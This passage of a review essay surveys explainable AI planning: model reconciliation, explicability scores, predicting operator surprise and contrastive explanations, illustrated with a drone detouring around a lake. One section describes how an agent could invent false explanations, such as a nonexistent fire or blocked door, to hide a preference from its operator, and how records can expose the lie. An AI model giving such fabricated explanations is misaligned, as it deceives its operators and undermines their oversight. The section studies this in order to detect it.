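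The experiments were small and compared versions of model reconciliation only with one another. The robot and the commander disagreed only about the map, so the results support the method for differences in knowledge but don't show whether it works for differences in preferences. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still cites studies with map visualisations as evidence that the method is natural and effective.

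### Finding out what the operator believes

The 2017 method assumes that the agent already has the operator's model, which is rarely true. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a version that looks for one explanation to work for every model the operator might have. In their demonstration, four uncertain facts gave sixteen possible models. An explanation that covers all of them may tell operators things they already know, so the agent can instead ask about an uncertain fact and explain only if necessary. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lets the agent assign probabilities to the operator's possible beliefs, but leaves open how the agent would learn those probabilities.

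*On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) replaces the guess with a dialogue. The robot proposes its plan with an explanation, and the person accepts it, says why the plan looks impossible, rejects corrections that don't apply to their model, or offers a more efficient plan. In one example, block A sits on block B, and a person who wants B on top of A thinks a single action will do. The robot explains that it must be holding a block to stack it. The person adds a step for picking up B, and the robot explains that nothing may be on top of a block it picks up. The person then accepts the robot's four-step plan.

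The person still has a mistaken belief about how unstacking works, but it doesn't affect this plan, so the robot can't notice it until they discuss a different arrangement of blocks. Agreement on one plan is as weak a sign of shared beliefs as it is of shared preferences. The method also assumes that both sides are truthful and communicate perfectly, and Dung and Son tested it with a program in place of the person.

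*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer the mismatch from the user's question. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, the language model searches the robot's records for a reason. The robot may not know that type of object, may not have located one in the room, may never have learned the action, or may believe that some precondition is missing.

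In simulated tests, the explanations were correct in 100% of runs about objects the robot had not located and 78.8% of runs about missing preconditions. The second figure rose to 92.4% when the prompt explained unusual names, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. A model that had the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse. These two tests used only 24 scenes, each run three times. One of the researchers and the same language model that had produced the answers graded them.

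The user can also correct the robot, which is useful when its cameras are wrong. If the robot says that a drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its model. But every mismatch the system can identify concerns knowledge or ability, and Besch and colleagues leave goals and the optimality of plans to future work. If someone asked a drone with this system why it can't fly over the lake, it would probably find that the action is available and reply that it can, which would be true but wouldn't explain why it took a detour.

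### Understanding a preference without sharing it

The main objection to model reconciliation is that it treats the agent's model as the standard. This is reasonable when the models differ about facts, at least if the agent has seen something the operator has not. An operator who learns that a fire is blocking the direct route has good reason to change their mind about which route is best.

With preferences, however, learning that the drone's w is 2 lets the operator predict the detour, because it is now optimal in their model of the drone. But it gives them no reason to raise their own w from 0, and it doesn't show that the drone should dislike water. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet considered differences in the cost function, where a planner usually represents such preferences, although the definition of model reconciliation covers such differences.

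An apparent preference may also contain a factual claim that someone can check. If each minute over water carries the earlier 0.1% risk of losing the drone, w = 2 treats a lost drone as equivalent to 2,000 minutes of delay. The operator can compare the 0.1% with accident records, and should accept a lower w if the true risk is smaller. Accident records can't settle the 2,000 minutes, because that figure is a judgement about how much losing the drone matters compared with delay. "Flying over the water is too dangerous" combines the risk estimate with this judgement, so the operator should ask the drone for both figures.

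*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the objection. In its method, the person questions the agent's reasons and raises counterarguments, and the dialogue ends when the person indicates that they understand, whether or not they agree. The paper proves that every such dialogue ends and can reach this understanding, but the proof assumes that the person adds the agent's arguments to their model of how the agent reasons.

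When an agent and its operator have different preferences, helping the operator understand the difference is a reasonable aim. An operator who knows the drone's w can predict its flights and decide whether to change that value, though this doesn't settle whose preference should prevail. The 2017 paper also allows for disagreement, since the person can negotiate a change to the robot's model after hearing the explanation.

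### Convincing explanations that are false

The same search can produce lies if it no longer has to move the operator's model towards the agent's. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give an example in which a commander asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool and wonders why it plans a roundabout route. The shortest true explanation requires two changes to the commander's map, because rubble blocks the way in two places. The robot could instead deny that there is a door between the engine room and the pool, or claim that rubble is blocking the door. Each lie requires only one change and makes the robot's plan look just as good.

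A false explanation can therefore be shorter than a true one, and people may accept it more readily. It is harder to find because the agent has to search many more models. The plan doesn't have to be optimal in the agent's own model, since the agent can look for any story that makes the plan seem optimal. At the lake, the drone could invent a fire to explain a detour that came from the weight it gives to avoiding water. The operator would then accept the detour and have no reason to question that weight.

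Chakraborti and Kambhampati reply that this behaviour doesn't arise by accident, because someone has to program it. They make one exception for minimal explanations, which leave out facts even when honest and may leave the operator's other mistakes uncorrected. They also argue that deception is hard to justify when people work with the same system repeatedly, because it can erode trust. They compare this with medicine, where doctors now accept deceiving patients for their own good less than they once did, and where courts have usually ruled against doctors who deceived patients without consent when treatment failed. Designers who want an agent that may deceive for the greater good should get the user's consent beforehand.

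The reply about programming is convincing for a planner whose search allows only true corrections. It is weaker for a language model, whose explanations have no such restriction, and Okcu and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. An operator with the drone's flight records can check its explanation by looking for the fire in them, then rerunning the planner with the weight on water set to zero. If the records show no fire and the new plan goes straight across the lake, the explanation was false and the detour came from the drone's preference.

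## Can the agent predict which of its plans will surprise the operator?

Operators check an agent's explanation only after something has puzzled them. An agent that could predict which plans would puzzle its operator could explain itself beforehand or choose a different plan. Explaining early seems to help. LeMasurier (2024) compared robots that predicted problems and explained them in advance with robots that explained failures afterwards. People trusted the robots that explained in advance more, and rated their explanations as more timely and easier to understand.

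Those robots predicted failures, but the drone's detour around the lake is not a failure by the drone's own criteria. To predict the surprise, the drone needs some idea of what its operator expects.

### How far a plan is from the expected one

Researchers call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues turn this into a score. The operator's model of the agent gives a set of expected plans, and a function D measures the distance between two plans. The explicability of a plan π falls as this quantity rises:

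the smallest D(π, π′) over all expected plans π′.

A plan gets the best score if it matches any of the expected plans. The agent looks for the highest-scoring plan among those it can carry out.

The distance between plans can depend on their costs or their actions. With the invented figures for the lake example, an operator who gives water no weight considers the 26-minute detour 6 minutes worse than the best plan. The drone must calculate this difference using the operator's weight. Under its own weight of w = 2, the detour is better by 6, so the drone would not predict that it will surprise the operator.

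Comparing plans by cost can give a different answer from comparing them by actions. Suppose the operator knows about the drone's preference and expects it to fly around the lake clockwise, but it goes anticlockwise, which takes just as long. The cost distance is zero, although the two flights share almost no actions. If the drone instead flies the expected route but hovers for six minutes, only one action differs, but the flight takes six minutes longer. An operator watching a live map would probably notice the unexpected direction at once, while one who sees only delivery times would notice only the delay from hovering.

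An operator may expect a plan without liking it. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish what an observer wants the agent to do from what the observer thinks it will do. After ten detours, an operator will expect the eleventh, even if they would prefer a quicker flight. The researchers suggest that the need for explicable behaviour may fade in this way as people get used to an agent's quirks. The operator would then no longer be surprised, but their preferences would still differ from the agent's.

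An agent can also take the distance into account when it plans. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. If it has trouble moving around, its cheapest plan may be to break the light bulbs. They propose that the agent minimise

cost(π) + α × distance from the expected plan,

where α sets how much expectations count.

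In the lake example, if the drone measures distance by cost and the operator's weight on water is v, minimising the sum is the same as planning with a single weight of (w + αv)/(1 + α). With w = 2, v = 0 and α = 1, that weight is 1, at which the direct route and the detour tie. With any larger α, the drone crosses the water. A drone that tries not to surprise its operator therefore partly adopts the operator's preference, even if nobody intended that.

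### Learning expectations from labels

An agent rarely has access to its operator's model, so Zhang and colleagues have people label robot plans instead. A person labels each action with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting, storing or observing, and leaves the action unlabelled if it makes no sense. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label.

In one example, a rover picks up a resource next to a storage area. It then drives off in another direction, which might be to observe something, and promptly turns back, which gets a blank label. A statistical model trained on labelled plans like this one predicts the labels for new plans, and the planner uses these predictions to guide its search.

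Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but all looked the same, so a plan that avoided the heavy ones could seem roundabout. Thirteen people labelled videos of the robot doing eight tasks. They could make sense of 77.8% of the actions in the robot's least-effort plans and 97.3% of the actions in its explicable plans, and their average comprehensibility rating rose from 6.92 to 9.65 out of 10. The researchers had picked tasks in which the least-effort plan was likely to confuse people, so the gain would be smaller in ordinary work.

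This clarity made the robot's plans less efficient. In one task, the robot lifted a heavy block that it would have left in place under its most efficient plan. In separate simulations with a rover, plans that took the predicted labels into account were 0.4% to 12% longer on average in all six trials.

The method can miss surprising plans because, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, an operator may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it. At the lake, an operator could label every leg of the detour "delivering the package", since the drone is clearly flying round to the dropoff point. The detour would then score 100% even though it puzzles the operator. Chakraborti and colleagues also question how well expectations learned from a crowd fit any one person, because people can expect very different things of the same task.

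### Simulating the operator's route planning

For routes, the agent may not need labels, because most people expect something short and direct. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* (Reitter, Xu and colleagues, 2015) used a computer model of how people plan routes. At each position, the model picks the available straight line that brings it closest to the goal, and it backtracks if it gets stuck. It doesn't search for the shortest path. Two researchers had built the model earlier and compared it with routes that people set for simulated search-and-rescue robots.

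When the robot's path differs from the simulated one, the system gives a spoken explanation in case the operator is surprised, for example that the robot has planned a path around a table and some broken glass. If the map treated the lake as passable, the simulated operator would go straight across, so the system would flag the drone's detour without needing an estimate of how much weight the operator gives to avoiding water. It would also flag the detour for an operator who already knew that the drone avoids water.

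Reitter and colleagues designed an experiment with four conditions: no explanations, explanations on request, continuous detailed explanations, and explanations only when the model predicted surprise. Participants had to watch the robot while doing another visual task. The researchers predicted that only the selective explanations would keep performance high on both tasks. The idea is sensible, but they published the paper before finishing the experiment, which was planned for 40 participants, and do not appear to have published the results.

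A later model of the same family did closely match people's decisions about when to rely on an automated assistant. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) used the model to simulate people who were searching images in a drone interface and could consult the assistant. This is some support for simulating operators, although relying on an assistant differs from being surprised by a route.

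### Seven triggers for explaining in advance

Gervasio and colleagues ask what any reasonable teammate would expect, rather than using a detailed model of the operator. They list seven situations in which an agent should explain itself without being asked. The drone examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | What the operator expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The agent will act as it has in the past | The drone flies around a lake it used to cross |
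| Unusual situation | Normal operation | It lands on a roof during a hailstorm |
| Limits of human knowledge | The agent has the same information as the operator | It avoids a fire the operator can't see |
| Preference violation | The agent will keep to its stated preferences | It crosses water because its battery is low |
| Indistinguishable effects | The agent will do the obvious thing | It goes anticlockwise when clockwise is just as quick |
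| Plan deviation | The agent will carry on with its plan | It turns back for a more urgent package |
| Indirect trajectory | The agent will head for its goal | It goes to a supply depot first |

Designers and supervisors often give an agent preferences that it cannot always satisfy. The agent can easily check whether a plan violates one of these preferences. If it does, the agent should admit this when it explains the plan and give the reason.

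But this trigger would not apply to the original detour, because there the drone is following its preference. The detour might still count as an indirect trajectory, or as a historical deviation if the drone had crossed the lake before. The robot that vacuums at three in the morning breaks no preference it has been given, and if it has no routine to depart from, probably none of the seven triggers applies.

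When plans have indistinguishable effects, Gervasio and colleagues suggest that the agent look for and mention alternatives with different actions but similar outcomes. In their example, a firefighting drone announces the order in which it will put out two fires and adds that the reverse order would be just as effective.

A preference gap can spoil this explanation, because the agent uses its own preferences to judge which plans are equally good. For a drone with w = 1, the direct route and the detour both cost 26, so it would tell the operator that either is fine. An operator who cares only about time would find this confusing, since one route is 6 minutes slower. The drone could avoid this mistake by comparing the routes on time and water separately, as well as on its combined score.

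Gervasio and colleagues tested advance explanations with four participants, who had to work out what a group of drones was doing in a fictional firefighting and rescue mission. The study did not test each trigger separately. All four participants found the explanations useful, and their questions showed that they also wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities. The participants strongly preferred saving people to putting out fires. Their approval of the explanations is encouraging, but a study of four people can't show how many surprises the triggers would catch or how many needless explanations they would produce.

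### Giving up some reward to meet expectations

In explicable policy search, an agent learns by trial and error to do well at its task and to behave roughly as people expect. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), have it maximise

expected total reward − λ × KL(p_A ‖ p_H).

Here p_A is the probability of each possible course of events under the agent's behaviour, and p_H is the probability the person would assign to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. λ sets how much the agent gives up to reduce that difference.

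The person's expectations may rest on a mistaken idea of how the world works, on a different reward, or on both. Gong and Zhang show people pairs of short clips, ask which one they would have expected more, and fit a single score to the answers rather than estimating the two causes separately.

In three of four simulated navigation tasks, the agent earned 1% to 2% less than one that ignored the simulated person's expectations. In the fourth, it earned slightly more. The agent detoured around a pit when the person wrongly thought that passing close by was risky, but it didn't take the expected route when that route led through sand where it could get stuck.

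These tests provide little evidence about preference gaps, because Gong and Zhang gave the person and the agent the same reward in all four tasks and varied only the person's beliefs, although the theory allows the rewards to differ. They also set λ by hand.

Gong and Zhang's driving study with human participants shows why an agent shouldn't simply do what people expect. A simulated car was driving on a sleety day when the car in front suddenly slowed down. Twelve of the 14 people who trained the agent expected the brakes to work well. An agent trained only on their answers braked and came dangerously close to the car in front, while one trained only on reward changed lanes immediately. Gong and Zhang's agent braked, then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated it 7.6 out of 10 on average, against 5.9 for the agent that only braked and 5.0 for the one that changed lanes immediately.

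A single score makes learning easier, but it doesn't show why people expect what they do. One operator may expect the direct route because they don't mind water, and another because they haven't heard about a fire. Both would give the same answers about the clips, so the drone would make the same compromise with each. The second operator would have been happy with the detour if the drone had mentioned the fire.

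### Behaving as expected or explaining

An agent that can talk can also keep its plan and tell the operator something that makes the plan less surprising. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explanations as actions with their own costs. The planner tracks both the real state of the task and what the person believes about it, and looks for the lowest-cost combination of acting and explaining that the person will accept as a good plan.

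The example is again the search-and-rescue robot whose commander has an outdated map. Each ordinary move carries a penalty of 10. When each explanation carries a penalty of 1, the robot takes its own best route and explains that one passage is clear and another is blocked. When the penalty for each explanation is 100, it goes through a door that the commander believes is locked. The commander sees the door open, so the robot only needs to mention the blocked passage. If the planner prefers but doesn't require a plan that looks optimal to the commander, the robot drops that explanation too.

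At the lake, a drone with w = 2 would save the equivalent of 6 minutes, by its own measure, by taking the detour. It should therefore explain the detour if the explanation costs less than that, and otherwise fly straight across. The published method can't make this choice because it assumes that the agent and the person assign the same cost to every action. It allows them to differ about facts, abilities and goals, but not about how bad it is to fly over water. To handle this choice, an explanation would also have to change the action costs in the operator's model of the drone.

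The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly what the person believes, and it needs a lot of computation. With five or ten differences between the agent's model and the person's, it solved 39 of 75 standard planning problems within the time limit. An earlier method that searched through possible corrections to the person's model solved 22.

### When people want a home robot to explain itself

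In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a robot that helps in the kitchen. In one scenario, the user asks it to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and it drives past the cups to open the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door with its hands full. Participants read at least three of six scenarios, rated how surprised they were, and said whether they wanted an explanation.

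Across 120 responses, each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. That supports using surprise to trigger explanations, although surprise left much of the variation unexplained, and every scenario featured an action the researchers thought people would find odd.

Participants gave explanations that named the key circumstances behind the robot's action an average usefulness rating of 4.38 out of 5. Long lists of the robot's beliefs got 3.88, and statements of its overall goal got only 1.59. "I am delivering the package" would probably be just as unhelpful to an operator puzzled by the detour. None of the explanations was about a preference, so the study doesn't show how people would rate "I avoid flying over water".

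Wang and colleagues also propose a simple way for a robot to decide when to speak. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that a particular user would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it to the list. They built this into a simulated robot but did not test it with users.

The list of behaviours already explained takes very little compute to maintain and limits repetition, but it doesn't record the agent's reasons. Once the drone has explained that it turns along the shore to avoid water, it will make the same turn without explanation from then on, even if the reason is a fire.

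### Too many warnings

An agent could prevent nearly every surprise by explaining everything, but the operator would soon stop listening. Reitter and colleagues warn that explanations can distract and overload people, who may have their own work to do and several robots to watch.

Even a fairly good predictor would produce many needless warnings if surprises are rare. Suppose 5 flights in 100 would surprise the operator, and the drone correctly flags 4 of them but also flags 10% of the other 95. It gives 13 or 14 warnings, fewer than a third of which are useful. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much trouble a surprise causes. An operator who would abort the flight without a warning might put up with the extra messages, but one who wouldn't mind the surprise probably wouldn't.

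Explaining an agent's behaviour at the outset may make many later explanations unnecessary. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) told some participants in advance how an unfamiliar robot would behave, then measured how willing they were to do their own task while it worked. They found that these explanations can help counteract the novelty of watching a new robot.

Telling the operator in advance should work better for standing preferences than for events such as a fire next week, which no general statement could cover. A drone with w = 2, for example, could tell its operator once that it will fly up to two extra minutes to avoid a minute over water, and that would cover every lake on the map.

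### The surprises that a wrong model misses

Every method here relies on an assumption about what the operator expects, and fails where that assumption is wrong. Suppose the drone's designers think everyone would rather avoid water, so they give the simulated operator a weight of 2 as well. The detour is then the simulated operator's best plan, so its distance from the expected plan is zero and the drone gives no warning. But the real operator, whose weight is 0, sees a flight that is 6 minutes too long.

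When designers take a preference for granted, they probably don't mention it, and they probably also build it into their model of the operator. The agent's predictions of surprise are therefore likely to be least reliable for unstated preferences, which are the ones the operator most needs to hear about.

The problem is even harder when the operator has the unstated preference. If the operator cares about a bird reserve on the lake and the drone's model has no birds in it, the direct route has the lowest cost, and the simulated route planner also flies over the reserve. Labels could reveal the problem only if the training plans included a flight over the reserve and someone left it unlabelled. In Zhang and colleagues' robot experiment, the lowest-cost plan differed from the most explicable one in only 4 of the 23 training problems. A training set of that size for the drone could easily contain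 no reserve.

A drone that is unsure of the operator's weight v can check a range of values. The detour is 6 minutes worse than the direct route at v = 0, the equivalent of 3 minutes worse at v = 0.5, and no worse once v reaches 1. If all of these values seem possible, the drone should mention the detour. Checking a wider range leads to more warnings, because it includes more possible operators who would be surprised. The check also can't reveal a concern that the model leaves out.

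Triggers such as a departure from past behaviour are a useful backup, because they don't depend on why the operator expects something. They would prompt the drone to alert the operator the first time it flew around a lake it used to cross, even if its model of the operator was completely wrong. But if the drone had flown over the reserve every day while the operator wasn't looking, they would not prompt it to mention that route.

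## Can the operator find the difference by comparing plans?

Operators know what plan they expected, so they can ask the planner for it and compare it with the agent's plan. This doesn't require the agent to have a model of the operator, or the operator to know the agent's weights. The operator only needs some alternative to ask about.

### Why this plan and not that one?

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list questions that a planner should be able to answer, starting with "Why did you do that?" If the plan is short and easy to follow, they think the person usually means "Why did you do A, when I would have done B?" Researchers call this a contrastive question. "Because it got me closer to the goal" doesn't answer it, since B might have done that too. A good answer shows that B leads to a worse plan, or at least to one that is no better, so the planner needs some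 measure for comparing the two plans.

The operator may judge plans by a different measure from the one the planner used. Fox and colleagues suggest that the agent should then point out the difference, and they count this as a valid explanation if the agent's plan really is better by the agent's measure. The drone could directly reveal the difference in preferences by replying that the operator's route is quicker, but that the drone also counts minutes over water.

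People tend to ask contrastive questions. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. About 90% of the 168 contrasted part of the plan with an alternative. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action. Only 17 were about why the plan left an action out. If operators behave the same way, they will question a needless detour much more often than a missing precaution.

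Naming the alternative in the question also makes the answer shorter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and preferences that fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched its own card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of someone else's, the answer has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use its own. The first is a fact and the second is a preference, so the operator can tell which one they disagree with.

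### Replanning under a constraint

Krarup and colleagues built a system that answers contrastive questions by making a new plan:

1. The operator asks about part of a plan, such as why the drone doesn't fly straight across the lake.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, here that the drone must fly straight across, and adds it to the planning problem.
3. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
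4. A separate program checks that the new plan is valid for the original problem.
5. The operator sees both plans and their costs side by side, with the differences highlighted.
6. The operator stops, or asks another question about the original problem or the restricted one.

With the same invented figures as before, the drone's plan is the 26-minute detour, which avoids the water. Forcing the direct route gives a 20-minute plan with 6 minutes over water. The operator can see that the direct route is quicker and worse only in its time over water, so the drone must be counting that time against it. If the direct route had come back at 30 minutes, the operator would have found a knowledge gap instead, because the drone knew about something the operator didn't, such as a headwind.

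The answer depends on the exact constraint the operator adds to the planning problem. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) gives an example with two trucks, two drivers and two packages for different places. The user wonders why one truck can't deliver both packages, and asks the planner to load the first package onto the truck that is carrying the second. If the planner replans from the beginning with that action required, it swaps the packages and still sends both trucks. If it keeps the original plan up to that action and replans from there, one truck delivers both. But in a variant where one driver starts far away, the resulting plan still includes that driver's long walk to the trucks, although the other driver could do the job. Planning the parts before and after the action separately removes the walk.

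The same problem can arise with the lake. Suppose the operator requires only that the drone fly over water at some point. A drone with w = 2 might cross the edge of the lake and then follow the shore, taking 27 minutes, 1 of them over water. It would prefer this route to the direct one because, by its own measure, this route scores 29 and the direct route scores 32, and lower is better. The operator would see a slower plan and might wrongly conclude that crossing the lake saves no time.

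A comparison may also reveal a weakness in the planner instead of a preference. Krarup and colleagues tested their method with randomly generated questions on standard planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the restricted plans scored better than the originals by the planner's own measure, so those originals were not optimal. The operator should therefore check how the agent scores both plans. If the direct route scores better, the drone's search missed it, and the detour is weak evidence of the drone's preferences.

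The constraints typically added less than four seconds to the planning time, but the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 restricted problems. When the planner returns nothing, the operator can't be sure that their alternative is impossible.

Krarup and colleagues gave 20 volunteers a plan for warehouse robots. Ten saw the highlighted comparisons and costs, while the other ten saw only the two plans side by side. The first group asked more questions on average (5.1 against 3.7) and was more satisfied with the explanations (a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3). The researchers did not test what the participants had understood, so the study suggests that people like highlighted comparisons but doesn't show whether they can use them to find a difference in preferences.

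### Working out the weights

The drone's choice at the lake also gives a lower bound on its weight, w. The two routes tie at w = 1, so a drone that prefers the detour has a w of at least 1.

To find an upper limit, the operator can ask for plans on other maps, without flying any of the routes. In the next table, the drone's w is 1.7, but the operator doesn't know this.

| Direct route | Detour | Weight at which they tie | Drone's choice | What the operator now knows |
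|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min, 6 over water | 26 min | 1 | Detour | w is at least 1 |
| 20 min, 4 over water | 32 min | 3 | Direct | w is between 1 and 3 |
| 20 min, 5 over water | 30 min | 2 | Direct | w is between 1 and 2 |
| 20 min, 6 over water | 29 min | 1.5 | Detour | w is between 1.5 and 2 |

This is the same binary search that Amin and colleagues describe, except that here the operator is learning the agent's weight.

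A single comparison can't separate two weights. Suppose the drone also adds u minutes for each minute near power lines, and the direct route has 3 such minutes. The drone's choice of the detour then shows only that 6w + 3u is at least 6. A drone with w = 1 and u = 0 fits, but so does one with w = 0 and u = 2, which adds nothing for water. Asking about the same two routes again won't help. The operator needs a map where the direct route crosses water but stays clear of power lines, and similar maps that isolate each of the other weights. Real routes seldom differ in only one respect, so made-up maps are more useful than flight records.

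These calculations also assume that the drone adds up weighted costs. If no weight can express its preference, the answers may contradict one another or never give an upper limit.

### Letting the agent choose the alternatives

An operator who has no particular route in mind can't ask for one. Sukkerd and colleagues have the agent pick the alternatives instead. For each criterion, the agent looks for a Pareto-optimal plan that improves on its own plan by at least a set amount on that criterion, while doing as well as possible on the others. If no plan does better on that criterion, the agent tells the user so in its explanation.

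The explanation then follows a template that gives the alternative, what it would improve, what it would make worse, and the agent's judgement that the gain isn't worth the loss. In the lake example, it might read: "I could save 6 minutes by flying straight across. However, I would then spend 6 minutes over water. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra time over water." To describe a robot's intrusiveness, the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive, since a total penalty would mean little to the user.

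The minimum improvement affects which alternative the operator sees. The corner route from earlier takes 24 minutes, 3 of them over water. If the method requires a saving of at least 1 minute, it will offer this route, which spends less time over water than the direct route. If it requires at least 4 minutes, it will offer the direct route. The operator learns less about the drone's weight from the corner route, because the drone's rejection of it shows only that w is at least 2/3. But an operator who wants at most 3 minutes over water would recognise it as the right route, and they could not have got it by adjusting w.

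### Can people spot a mismatch?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 99 gave valid answers. Each participant received a set of priorities expressed as prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and judged three routes that a delivery robot proposed for crossing a building. Half of the routes in the study were the best by the participant's assigned priorities. The robot had planned the others using randomly chosen priorities that did not match the participant's.

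All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw an explanation with one to three alternatives. Participants decided whether the robot's route was the best available by their priorities and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 7.1. This doesn't mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right. The paper doesn't give raw accuracy rates, but its statistical model implies the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and route:

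| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people did slightly worse than chance at recognising that the robot's priorities differed from theirs, and they were about as confident as when the priorities matched. Showing an operator only a plan and its figures may therefore be a poor way to reveal a difference in preferences. The explanations helped a lot, although people still missed about a quarter of the mismatches. Average confidence rose by 0.42 points, from about 2.8 to 3.2.

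Much of the benefit probably came from seeing the alternatives. Participants without an explanation had to find a better route on the map themselves, while those with one could calculate and compare the price of each alternative. The statement about what was "worth it" may have added little.

The experiment fixed everyone's priorities in advance, so it leaves open whether people can do the same with their own. Participants could use a calculator and had passed a test on applying the prices, whereas few operators could put a price on a robot driving through someone's office. Some operators might discover what they prefer only by looking at the alternatives, as the rover scientists at NASA did, but this experiment could not show that.

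### Wishes that exclude one another

Some operators would find it easier to list what they want from a plan than to give weights or name a route. Suppose an operator wants the drone to arrive within 26 minutes, stay off the water and keep away from a school. The detour passes the school, and a route around both the lake and the school takes 35 minutes. The drone can satisfy any two of these wishes, but not all three.

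*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes a tool that finds such conflicts. It looks for sets of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, but where dropping any one wish makes the rest possible. If the operator asks why the drone flies past the school, the tool can answer that avoiding it would mean giving up either the deadline or the dry route. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann also look for the smallest change to the limits that would remove a conflict, which here could be extending the deadline by 9 minutes.

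Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested the tool on three tasks, with 100 people for each. In one, participants planned a parent's afternoon of shopping, sports and school runs. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. Half of them could ask why a plan didn't satisfy a wish. On average, these participants found better combinations in all three tasks. The difference was statistically significant by the end of the family task and a package delivery task, but not in a task with a Mars rover.

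The comparison somewhat favours the tool. The researchers excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked for one, and could not exclude comparable people from the other group. The people who remained in the explanation group may therefore have been more engaged than the other group.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model makes such a tool more useful. All 131 participants worked on a version of the family task with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. The other group could write questions in their own words, and a language model translated between the participants and the planning software.

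The language model group scored 20.8 out of 27 on average and the template group scored 20.5, but the difference was not significant. The language model group found the explanations more helpful and asked half as many questions, although a single question from this group could trigger several queries to the software.

In an earlier pilot, people had struggled to think of questions, so the language model also suggested some. These made up 62% of the questions asked by the group using the model. Suggestions should help operators who don't know where to start, but the model bases them on goals already in the system, so they are unlikely to reveal a preference that nobody has listed.

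### Offering several plans at once

A planner that doesn't know the operator's preferences can offer a small set of different plans and let the operator choose. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012), in *Generating diverse plans to handle unknown and partially known user preferences*, propose two ways to pick the set.

If nothing is known about the preferences, the planner looks for plans that differ as much as possible in their actions, in the states they pass through, or in how their actions depend on one another. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), an earlier version of the work, bases this on the assumption that the more two plans differ in these respects, the less likely the user is to value them equally. The assumption can fail at the lake, where the clockwise and anticlockwise detours would count as very different plans but offer no real choice to an operator who only wants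 speed.

If the planner knows which criteria matter but not their exact weights, it can judge a set of plans by finding the lowest weighted sum in the set for each likely choice of weights, then averaging the results. Suppose the operator's w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The direct route alone averages 26, and so does the detour. With both on offer, the operator can pick whichever suits them, and the average falls to 24.5. Adding the corner route doesn't lower it further, because one of the other two has a lower weighted sum at every w. This method therefore gives the planner no reason to offer the corner route, although some operators would want it.

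More plans improve the chance that one will suit the operator, but they take longer to compute and to read. Borgo and colleagues add that a wider choice doesn't stop people from asking why the planner selected a particular plan. If the operator weighs only time and water, picking the direct route over the detour still shows that their own w is at most 1.

### Drone operators who add constraints

Once an operator has found something wrong with a plan, they can correct it with a constraint. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) asked 24 people to act as the operator of a team of surveillance drones in six tasks. Each task came with a plan made by the software and an intelligence update that the software could not take into account. In one task, fog covered two cells of the map, but the software could not represent fog.

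Participants wrote down the plan they wanted and the instructions they would give the software. The researchers translated the instructions into temporal logic by hand and reran the planner. They then scored the plans with a more detailed model that included the new information, adding points for completed goals and subtracting them for each action.

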